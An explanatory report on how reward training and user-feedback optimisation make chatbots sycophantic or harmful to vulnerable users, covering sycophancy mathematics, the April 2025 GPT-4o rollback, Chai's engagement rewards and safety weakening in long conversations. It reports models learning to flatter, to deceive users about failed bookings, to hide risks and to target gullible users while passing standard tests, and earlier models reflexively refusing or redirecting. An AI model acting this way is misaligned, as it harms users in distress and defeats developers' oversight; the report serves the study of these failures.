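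People therefore seem to give replies lower ratings when they notice that the replies did harm. Someone who has sent a disastrous message to a former partner finds out quickly, but someone who has come to believe that the neighbours are spying on them does not know that anything has gone wrong. Stein-Erik Soelberg published his own conversations with ChatGPT, which suggests that he thought well of them. A user who dies also cannot rate the replies afterwards.

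These ratings are limited evidence of what users prefer. They come only from users who chose to give a rating, and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply at the decisive moment.

To test whether a reward model had the same preference as users, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write conversations in which a user wanted a claim confirmed or a decision made for them. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those picked did not rise or fall substantially as the samples grew, which suggests that the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them strongly.

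This counts against the simplest version of the approval explanation, at least for this reward model. Users gave more thumbs-up to disempowering conversations, but the reward model did not strongly prefer disempowering replies. It also offered little protection, because it did not always choose a better reply when the sample contained one. A flat average can hide opposite tendencies on different prompts, and *Who's in Charge?* notes that the reward model did sometimes prefer the disempowering reply. The grading was also noisy, since two replies with identical advice could receive different labels if one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

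Letting another language model do the judging doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had automated judges score replies for attractive qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model on the scores and compared it with models trained on paired instructions that suppressed the same qualities. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when training emphasised the qualities. However, the team had searched for qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones shifted the rate in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can produce sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

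### How a preference grows under optimisation

A weak preference could still have large effects if training enlarges it. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. In the ideal case described earlier, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a weight $w = e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Let $A$ equal 1 for a reply that affirms what the user believes and 0 for one that does not. Let $P_0$ be the share of affirming replies in the starting model and $P_\beta$ the share after training. The new share is the average of $A \times w$ over the starting model's replies, divided by the average of $w$. Subtracting the old share gives

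$$P_\beta - P_0 \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{0}[A\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{0}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_{0}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{0}[w]} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{0}\big(A,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

where the subscript 0 means that the averages are taken over replies from the starting model. The numerator is the covariance between affirming the user and the exponentiated reward. It is positive if affirming replies have a higher average weight than the others, and then training makes them more common. If they have a lower average weight, the same training makes them rarer. Everything in the formula refers to one particular prompt, including the conversation so far, so the share can rise in one conversation and fall in another.

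For a behaviour that a reply either shows or does not, the formula becomes

$$P_\beta - P_0 \;=\; \frac{P_0\,(1-P_0)\,(m_1-m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{0}[w]}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average weight of the affirming replies and $m_0$ is the average weight of the rest. If the starting model almost never affirms, $P_0(1-P_0)$ is close to zero, so a biased reward has little effect, at least under moderate pressure.

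In an invented example, a user writes that nothing will ever get better. The starting model affirms this in 20% of its replies and redirects the user in the other 80%. Raters who compare the two kinds of reply prefer the affirming one 73% of the time, so the reward model scores it one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, affirming replies have a weight of $e \approx 2.72$ and redirecting replies a weight of 1. The new share is

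$$\frac{0.2\times 2.72}{0.2\times 2.72+0.8\times 1}\approx 40\%$$

With $\beta = 2$ the weight is about 7.39 and the share reaches 65%. With $\beta = 5$ the share is 97%, although raters chose redirection in more than a quarter of their comparisons. Optimisation does not reproduce the raters' proportions, and when it is strong enough, it turns a majority preference into near-uniform behaviour.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting share and on the strength of the preference:

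| Starting share of affirming replies | Raters prefer affirmation | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% of the time | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | 59% of the time | 26% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% of the time | 8% | 3% |
| 1% | 73% of the time | 3% | 7% |

The 59% in the second row is roughly what the Meta figures imply for Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic data, excluding ties. It is only a rough guide, because those replies differed in many ways besides agreement and mostly concerned harmless subjects. The values of $\beta$ are illustrative and do not come from real products. With these numbers, an average preference as strong as the one in public data would make the problem worse without dominating the model's behaviour. A much stronger preference in particular kinds of conversation, like the one Chatbot Arena voters showed for invalid claims about conflicts, could have a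 larger effect.

Choosing the best of several drafts has a similar effect. For $N$ drafts, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the share equals

$$N\;\mathrm{Cov}_{0}\big(A,\;U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is a reply's rank, meaning the fraction of the starting model's replies that score no higher than it does. Only the order of the scores matters here, not the distance between them. Suppose that affirming replies always score higher, even by a hair. The best of four drafts is then a redirecting one only if all four redirect, which happens with probability $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. The user sees an affirming reply the other 59% of the time, and with 16 drafts the figure is 97%.

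### From raters' bias to the reward gap

The reward gap in the example came directly from the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that a person prefers the first reply. To extend this to many replies, Shapira and colleagues take every pairing of an affirming reply with a correcting one for a given prompt, calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the affirming reply, and average the results. If the formula fits people's choices exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two groups. If it fits only approximately, affirming replies still have the higher mean reward as long as the raters' bias towards them is large compared with the error.

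Even if raters prefer affirming replies in most comparisons, the average reward for affirmation can be lower. Rewards are based on log-odds, which have no lower limit, so a few affirming replies that raters almost always reject can outweigh many that they mildly like.

Raters could develop such a bias for more than one reason. Some may favour a reply because it seems kind to the user, even if they think the user is wrong. Others may share the user's mistake and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Chatbot Arena voters, who rate answers to their own questions, showed a strong preference for agreement with invalid claims about conflicts. This fits the conjecture, but the three datasets in the Meta study differed in too many other ways to show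 whether it is correct.

The researchers tested how often real reward models have such a gap with factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess or a challenge. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Publicly available reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128.

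On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, replies that supported the user's mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. The proportion was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes. On most prompts the corrections scored higher, so optimisation would usually have made the answers more accurate.

The results matched the theory's main prediction. When the researchers used best-of-$N$ selection, sycophantic answers became more common as $N$ grew on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less common on prompts where it favoured correction. An openly available Llama model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

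The 30–40% could overstate the preference for agreement itself, because the researchers did not control for length or tone. The instruction to support the user may have made the replies warmer or more confident, and reward models may score that style higher whatever the content. Whether the preference is for agreement or style hardly matters for predicting what a chatbot will do, since optimisation favours the agreeing replies in either case, but it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy. If style is the cause, a company could teach its model to write corrections in a warmer style.

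### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every reply that agrees:

$$\lambda \;=\; \max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If agreeing replies have the lower average weight, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the penalty removes exactly the advantage agreement had. Of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

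In the invented example, a penalty of one point returns the share of affirming replies to 20%. The share does not fall further because the penalty was meant only to prevent an increase. For a user in despair, 20% would be unacceptable. Lowering the share to 1% with $\beta = 1$ would take a penalty of about 4.2 points. That is well beyond what correcting the raters' bias requires, so choosing it would be a separate decision about safety.

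The penalty also depends on a program that can detect whether a reply agrees with the user. This is fairly easy for a question about muscle and fat, but in a conversation about suicide, the program would have to penalise "you're right that nothing will change" and not "that sounds unbearable", although both take the user's side in some sense. If it confused the two, training would discourage ordinary sympathy. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply their beliefs, and that a model under optimisation pressure may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test their penalty in training, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-$N$ selection.

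### Does the theory apply to conversations about suicide?

The experiments behind this theory used false beliefs with a known answer, but nobody can look up whether a hopeless person's life will improve. The covariance formula still applies, because it holds for any behaviour that can be measured in a reply, including encouragement of suicide. However, the 30–40% figure comes from general-knowledge questions, and a reward model may favour affirmation in a different share of conversations about suicide.

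A more serious objection is that people who see such replies may strongly dislike them. OpenAI put helpfulness first when it collected InstructGPT's training comparisons, but developers have since given raters more guidance on safety. Raters will presumably almost always reject a reply that praises a farewell note. Blatant encouragement would then receive a very low reward, and training would suppress it.

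But raters may be less strict with subtler replies. To extend the invented example, suppose that 2% of the starting model's replies openly endorse death, 18% gently affirm that things are hopeless, and 80% redirect the user. Raters prefer open endorsement to redirection only 1% of the time, but they prefer gentle affirmation to redirection 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, open endorsement falls from 2% to about 0.02% of replies, while gentle affirmation rises from 18% to 38%. A company that searched its chatbot's replies for obvious encouragement would see a great improvement, even though the chatbot now agreed more often with users in despair that things were hopeless.

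A tired rater might well mistake GPT-4o's gentle remark that calling a crisis line can "feel downright dangerous" for empathy. Its replies to Shamblin on his last night were not gentle, and it is hard to believe that any rater with safety instructions would have chosen them. Explaining those replies by rater approval requires a further assumption, such as that the reward model had never been trained on conversations like his and scored the replies on warmth alone.

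Training on human judgements has also taught chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and recommend help. Bai and colleagues used the same method and got far safer behaviour by adding comparisons about harm. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, nearly every conversation began with a recommendation to seek outside help. A chatbot that sought only approval would have no obvious reason to recommend this.

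This does not refute the theory, because the covariance can differ from one message to the next. A reward model might favour a referral when a user first mentions suicide, then favour dropping the subject once the user has refused help. That would explain why so many chatbots in the audit gave up quickly. But Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through almost ten refusals, so a developer can evidently overcome any such pressure. Because the theory can fit both good and bad replies, it explains little until someone measures the reward in these conversations.

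OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4o by taking the conversation with Carrier up to her objection to crisis lines, generating 64 replies that agree with her and 64 that look for another source of help, and scoring them all with the reward model it used in training. Higher scores for the agreeing replies would strongly support the approval explanation in that case, while lower scores would mean the cause had to lie elsewhere. None of the studies discussed here includes such a test for a product involved in a death.

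In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during the training of Claude 2 and found that the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, and that some forms then increased. But when they used the same reward model to choose among drafts from an earlier Claude model, two of the three forms they measured decreased. They concluded that training on text prediction and example replies probably also contributes to sycophancy, and that a reward model that strongly penalised it would have trained it away.

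### Replies that approval explains poorly

The argument about agreement has to be broadened to cover practical assistance. A user who asks a dangerous question usually wants an answer and will approve of a chatbot that gives one. In this sense, the proxy argument applies to the information that Adam Raine and Sam Nelson allegedly received. The measurements of sycophancy don't cover such replies, though. One would need to know how raters and reward models compare an answer with a refusal, which depends mainly on the company's rules and its instructions to raters.

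A preference for agreement only partly explains the reassurances that ChatGPT gave Bowen Wan. ChatGPT could have learned from approval to comfort worried users, but a detector of the kind Shapira and colleagues describe might count the reassurances as disagreement, because they contradicted her fear. The same problem applies to Gemini's alleged reply to Jonathan Gavalas's fear of dying. His father's lawsuit also describes a story that Gavalas did not bring to the conversation, which a preference for agreement cannot explain.

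A preference for pleasing replies explains Gemini's hostile reply to Vidhay Reddy least well of these cases. Training should have made such a reply rarer, but this kind of reinforcement learning multiplies probabilities and never sets them to zero. A reply that was possible before training therefore remains possible afterwards, and among hundreds of millions of users someone may eventually receive it. This doesn't explain why the model could produce the reply before training.

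## What happens when users' own approval becomes a training signal?

Hired raters follow a company's written instructions and have no stake in the conversations they judge. ChatGPT's users also judge its replies when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers, or come back the next day. A company can use these signals to train a model or to decide which version to release. The approval then comes from the person the reply was meant to help, who may be lonely, deluded or in despair.

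User feedback costs the company almost nothing and arrives in enormous quantities, but users, unlike paid raters, can't be instructed to put safety first. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that users' messages also reveal a good deal about the person giving the feedback, so a model can learn to please different people in different ways. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so training on those scores can teach it only what pleases raters in general.

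### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used this kind of feedback in the update to GPT-4o that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The company published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health.

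OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model handled memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If OpenAI is right, this counts against the idea that every reward learned from human judgement encourages sycophancy, though OpenAI does not explain what the primary signal consists of.

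A modest change in the weights of two signals can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose the total reward is

$$r(x,y)=w_1\,r_{\text{primary}}(x,y)+w_2\,r_{\text{users}}(x,y)$$

In an invented example, the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while the users' signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. The candid reply leads by 0.4 points under the original weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for the users' signal, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points if the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4. If the starting model flatters in 20% of its replies and $\beta = 5$, training cuts that share to about 3% with the original weights and raises it to about 40% with the new ones.

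OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users who had the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered attempts by malicious users to cause harm. No test required for release measured sycophancy.

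Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

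The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why did OpenAI release it?

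In a fuller account of the decision, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (New York Times, November 2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers had built many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version known internally as HH did best in these tests. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

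Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This warning seems more specific than the one in OpenAI's version. Both versions could be accurate if the Slack discussion was not a formal part of the testing, and OpenAI does say that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

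On this account, users' approval influenced the outcome twice, first through the reward and again when OpenAI chose between candidate models. Picking the most popular of several models optimises for approval, much like picking the highest-scoring of several drafts. A company that removed users' clicks from training could therefore still produce a flattering model if it kept releasing whichever version users liked best.

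Users' reactions to flattery were mixed. Those in the A/B test preferred HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal users complained about it as soon as it was released. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea "has potential". The people who complain in public may differ from those who click, or people may enjoy praise in a single reply but tire of it over a weekend.

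OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", favours the second possibility. The company wrote that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who eventually get tired of praise, but it might do less for someone like Stein-Erik Soelberg, who showed no sign of tiring of a chatbot that confirmed his delusions.

### What caused the sycophancy?

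OpenAI knows directly what it changed, how the tests came out, and when it released and withdrew the model, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have contributed, and it says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams "discovered the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

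Because the update combined several changes, the episode shows that a company's mix of rewards can make a model sycophantic, but it is weaker evidence that users' clicks were responsible. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and without a release test for sycophancy, OpenAI could easily have missed which of them increased it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that would separate the causes, such as retraining the same model without the clicks.

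The withdrawn update can't directly explain the best-documented deaths either. Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released it, and Zane Shamblin and Alice Carrier received their worst replies in June and July, well after the rollback. But the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG, had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. Raine may have been talking to GG in his last two weeks.

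Some evidence also suggests that user feedback shaped GPT-4o before April. In a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) attribute the model's sycophancy partly to an internal shift towards relying on one-click feedback from users. A personal web page with the same title (ziyunli) quotes further passages from the report, which describe a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, that used people's choices between pairs of replies. ChatGPT displayed such pairs millions of times a day.

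According to the quoted passages, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Users liked these versions, however, and engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. This evidence is second-hand, and the passages do not name its sources. It is consistent with OpenAI's first explanation, which describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of shaping its models. If the report is right, OpenAI withdrew HH but left other versions trained this way in use.

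### A training experiment with simulated users

Unlike the GPT-4o episode, an experiment can isolate the effect of user feedback. In 2024, before that episode, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users in four settings.

In each round, the model replied to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from individual replies labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, where each reply is rated on its own.

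| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, including violence and theft |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the risks |
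| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The original model behaved well except in some cases of advice about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), compared with Llama's eight billion.

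In that first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic because many people with a drug problem would prefer an honest answer. The researchers therefore had most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement. Even when 2% of users were "gameable", the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

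This result is expected from the covariance formula for how training amplifies a preference, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If a conversation reveals that the user will reward encouragement, the preferences of the other 98% don't affect which reply scores best. In practice, a model might fail to learn about such a small group, but this one did. The background descriptions in the main experiment hinted that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted these users when the researchers did not tell it they were gullible.

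This kind of targeting would be very hard to see in a company's ordinary statistics. If a chatbot harmed only the vulnerable 2% of users, and all of them, the other 98% would have no harm to report and the 2% would still give it good ratings. Standard tests might also miss it. Williams and colleagues ran public tests of sycophancy and toxic language on their models and often found little change. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original.

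### Did safety data or filtering help?

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety data into the training set, including comparisons Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the set. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

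The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

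When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified encouraging a harmful wish as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, so it is poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But the result suggests that a company couldn't reliably find the problem by reading the reasoning, because much of it would look caring.

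These results depend on the simulated users, some of whom Williams and colleagues designed to reward harmful replies. The experiment can therefore show how training on such feedback affects a chatbot, but not how many real people give it. Anthropic found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, which suggests that some do. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so little can be inferred about relationships that last for months. The researchers tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and did not produce notably more harm.

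The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and it's unclear whether anyone has repeated the training with current ones. Recent audits, such as the one by Nepal and colleagues, test finished chatbots rather than the effects of this training. The draft-selection experiment in *Who's in Charge?* used a much newer model and found no clear rise in disempowering replies, but a reward model trained on users' clicks might have selected different drafts.

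### Chai's reward for engagement

A thumbs-up expresses a user's opinion of a reply, but Chai Research, the company behind the Chai companion app, built a reward from what users did next. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) states that the goal was an entertaining chatbot that people would keep talking to.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available language model, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Chai then trained small reward models on data from its own users. The simplest version counted a reply as good if the user sent another message after it, and another version did so if the user did not press the button for a new reply. The chatbot wrote four drafts, and the reward model picked the one to display without changing the chatbot itself.

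Chai tested the system on real users. In one 30-day experiment, it gave separate groups of new users replies chosen by three different reward models and compared them with a group that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
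| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. Irvine and colleagues also report that conversation length rose by up to 70% in their tests, although most of the results they describe in detail are around 50% or lower. The paper is a rough draft, with some numbers still written as "X%", so its exact figures deserve some caution.

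The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back. The best reward model trained on star ratings increased conversation length by 9.8%, compared with about 50% for one trained on whether the conversation continued. Ratings were probably less useful for lengthening conversations because 84.3% of them gave the maximum of four stars.

When a user is in crisis, this kind of reward can favor harmful replies over helpful ones. If a reply persuades a suicidal person to close the app and phone a friend, the conversation ends, and the reward model learns to treat that reply like one that bored the user. A reply that deepens the crisis and keeps the person typing counts as a success. The measures Irvine and colleagues propose all concern engagement, so their tests could not have detected this problem.

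The Belgian man who confided in Eliza before his death was using Chai's app. In Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the company's co-founders, who also co-wrote the paper, said the app's model was originally based on GPT-J and that they had applied RLHF to it. One of them, Thomas Rialan, said it would be wrong to blame GPT-J's makers, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

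The company, the original model and the aim are therefore the same in both. But neither source says that the reward model in the paper selected the replies the man received, and some users in Chai's tests got replies without it. Even if it did select them, other causes could have contributed. A model fine-tuned on novels might well tell a user that they will live together in paradise, even without being rewarded for it.

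### Was ChatGPT optimised for engagement?

Sam Nelson's parents, among others, accuse OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. The complaints also describe very heavy use, such as Raine's alleged hundreds of chats a day and Shamblin's hours-long final conversation. Heavy use alone is not enough to establish what OpenAI was optimising, because it could result either from a product designed to hold people's attention or from a desperate person having nobody else he wanted to talk to.

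OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said OpenAI also looks at whether users return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them.

In its explanation of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it considers usage when deciding what to release. Its A/B tests look at "usage patterns" as well as clicks and choices between replies. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that a newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

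Schechner and colleagues quote a December memo in which Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They write that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of such training and could now benefit from its popularity. A person who had worked on the model told them it had produced a "wow" increase in daily users.

These reports support a limited version of the families' claim, that OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT every day, trained it on what users approved of, and considered usage when choosing between versions. Chai rewarded its model for replies that made conversations longer, but the reports do not show that OpenAI did the same. There is less to dispute about Chai and Meta's AI characters, because both companies' papers state that engagement is the target.

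In about 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", and that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks.

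OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Either way, more use is a doubtful sign that a chatbot is doing someone good. A count of daily users makes this harder to notice, because a student who asks one question about geometry and a boy who sends 300 messages about his despair each add one to the total.

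## Why do safeguards weaken in long and emotional conversations?

Alice Carrier and Zane Shamblin both got sound advice from ChatGPT at first and dangerous replies much later. OpenAI acknowledged a similar pattern within single conversations in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It explained that as a conversation gets longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so a chatbot that first pointed a user to a hotline may eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

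During a conversation, the text that the model reads before each reply changes to include the earlier messages and, in some products, notes saved from other conversations. The model's parameters stay the same, so the word "degrade" can mislead. An explanation of the failures has to identify what in that text matters, which could be its length, the user's distress, or the chatbot's own earlier replies.

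OpenAI's statement doesn't settle this, but it does explain a separate problem. Some replies got past the filters that should have blocked them, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

### Is length itself to blame?

A good test would keep the user's last message the same and vary the length of the conversation before it. Several experiments from 2026 do roughly this, and two of them concern users in serious trouble.

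*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers cut the conversations into stretches of up to 20 messages and had each model reply to every user message. They did not add these replies to the conversation, so every model responded to the same text. They then repeated the test with more of the original conversation included before each stretch. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

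This is the best available evidence for OpenAI's claim, but the comparison may be somewhat skewed, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and people who have such conversations may differ from other users. A language model also did the grading, and in an earlier check it agreed with human judgements only about 78% of the time. Even if both figures are accurate, the failure rate was already 30% without the extra messages, so most of the failures can't be attributed to very long conversations.

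*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study from the City University of New York and King's College London, found that the effect of a long conversation varied by model. The researchers gave five models the same concerning messages at different points in a simulated conversation with a user who became steadily more deluded. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall, and tended to get worse as the conversation went on. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer overall, and the longer conversation made them intervene more strongly. PC Gamer quotes a reply from the end of the full conversation in which Claude told the user to call a friend, a relative or a crisis line.

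The safer models' reaction makes sense because a long history contains more evidence that something is wrong. A single odd remark about a mirror could be a joke, but a hundred messages about mirrors are much harder to read that way. The study used only one invented user, so its ranking of the models may not hold for other delusions or for suicidal thoughts.

Experiments on ordinary questions also suggest that conversation length is not harmful in itself. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested three small models on factual yes-or-no questions, asked either alone or at the end of a conversation of 6 to 21 turns. The models mostly stayed as accurate or became more accurate as the conversation grew. The exception was a Qwen model in conversations that nudged it toward the wrong answer. As these conversations grew longer, it made more errors and less often answered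 that it didn't know.

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small version of GPT-4o completed 43 of 48 tasks when given a fresh prompt, but only 33 when given the dialogue history. Nobody in those dialogues was in distress, so at least some models have a general difficulty with long conversations. The same difficulty could also weaken the behavior they learned in safety training.

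### What the training data left out

Anthropic described a gap in its own safety data three years before OpenAI's statement. In the harmlessness conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies to continue the conversation. After a turn or two, the chatbot had often already said something bad, and both of the next replies followed from it. The reward model learned which of the two was worse but had little chance to learn what an excellent reply would be at that point.

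Bai and colleagues write that their models never learned how to give a sophisticated response to a harmful message beyond the first turn. A flat refusal was enough to earn a high harmlessness score, and refusing is easier to learn than helping. Earlier in the project, many of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained these models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness.

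The researchers wanted a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", one that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. To fix it more fully, they planned to collect new harmlessness data in which crowdworkers chose the best reply instead of the worst.

The conversations were also short, typically with about four comparisons each, whereas Shamblin's last conversation went on for hours. The reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices almost equally well at every turn after the first. This is mildly reassuring about short conversations, but it is little evidence about conversations with hundreds of messages.

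A chatbot trained on such data would recommend help when a user first mentioned suicide, but would have learned little about how to respond if the user refused. Nepal and colleagues found similar behavior in their audit, where many chatbots gave up after one refusal. The chatbots also seldom asked why the user didn't want help, which a negotiator would probably ask first.

If this explanation is right, the problem is in the data rather than in RLHF itself. The same algorithm could learn from comparisons between good and bad replies to a third or tenth refusal. The explanation's main weakness is that it extrapolates from one company's 2022 data. OpenAI has not published the preference data behind GPT-4o, so outsiders can't check whether it had the same gap.

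RLHF as companies commonly apply it may still contribute somewhat to this weakening, because it scores one reply at a time, and a reply that gently drops the subject of a hotline may be more pleasant than one that raises it again.

### Drift away from the assistant character

A base model can write in the voice of almost any character, and later training teaches it to write as one, the helpful assistant. Persona drift is when the model gradually moves away from that character during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers working with Anthropic, describes a way to measure this drift inside three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

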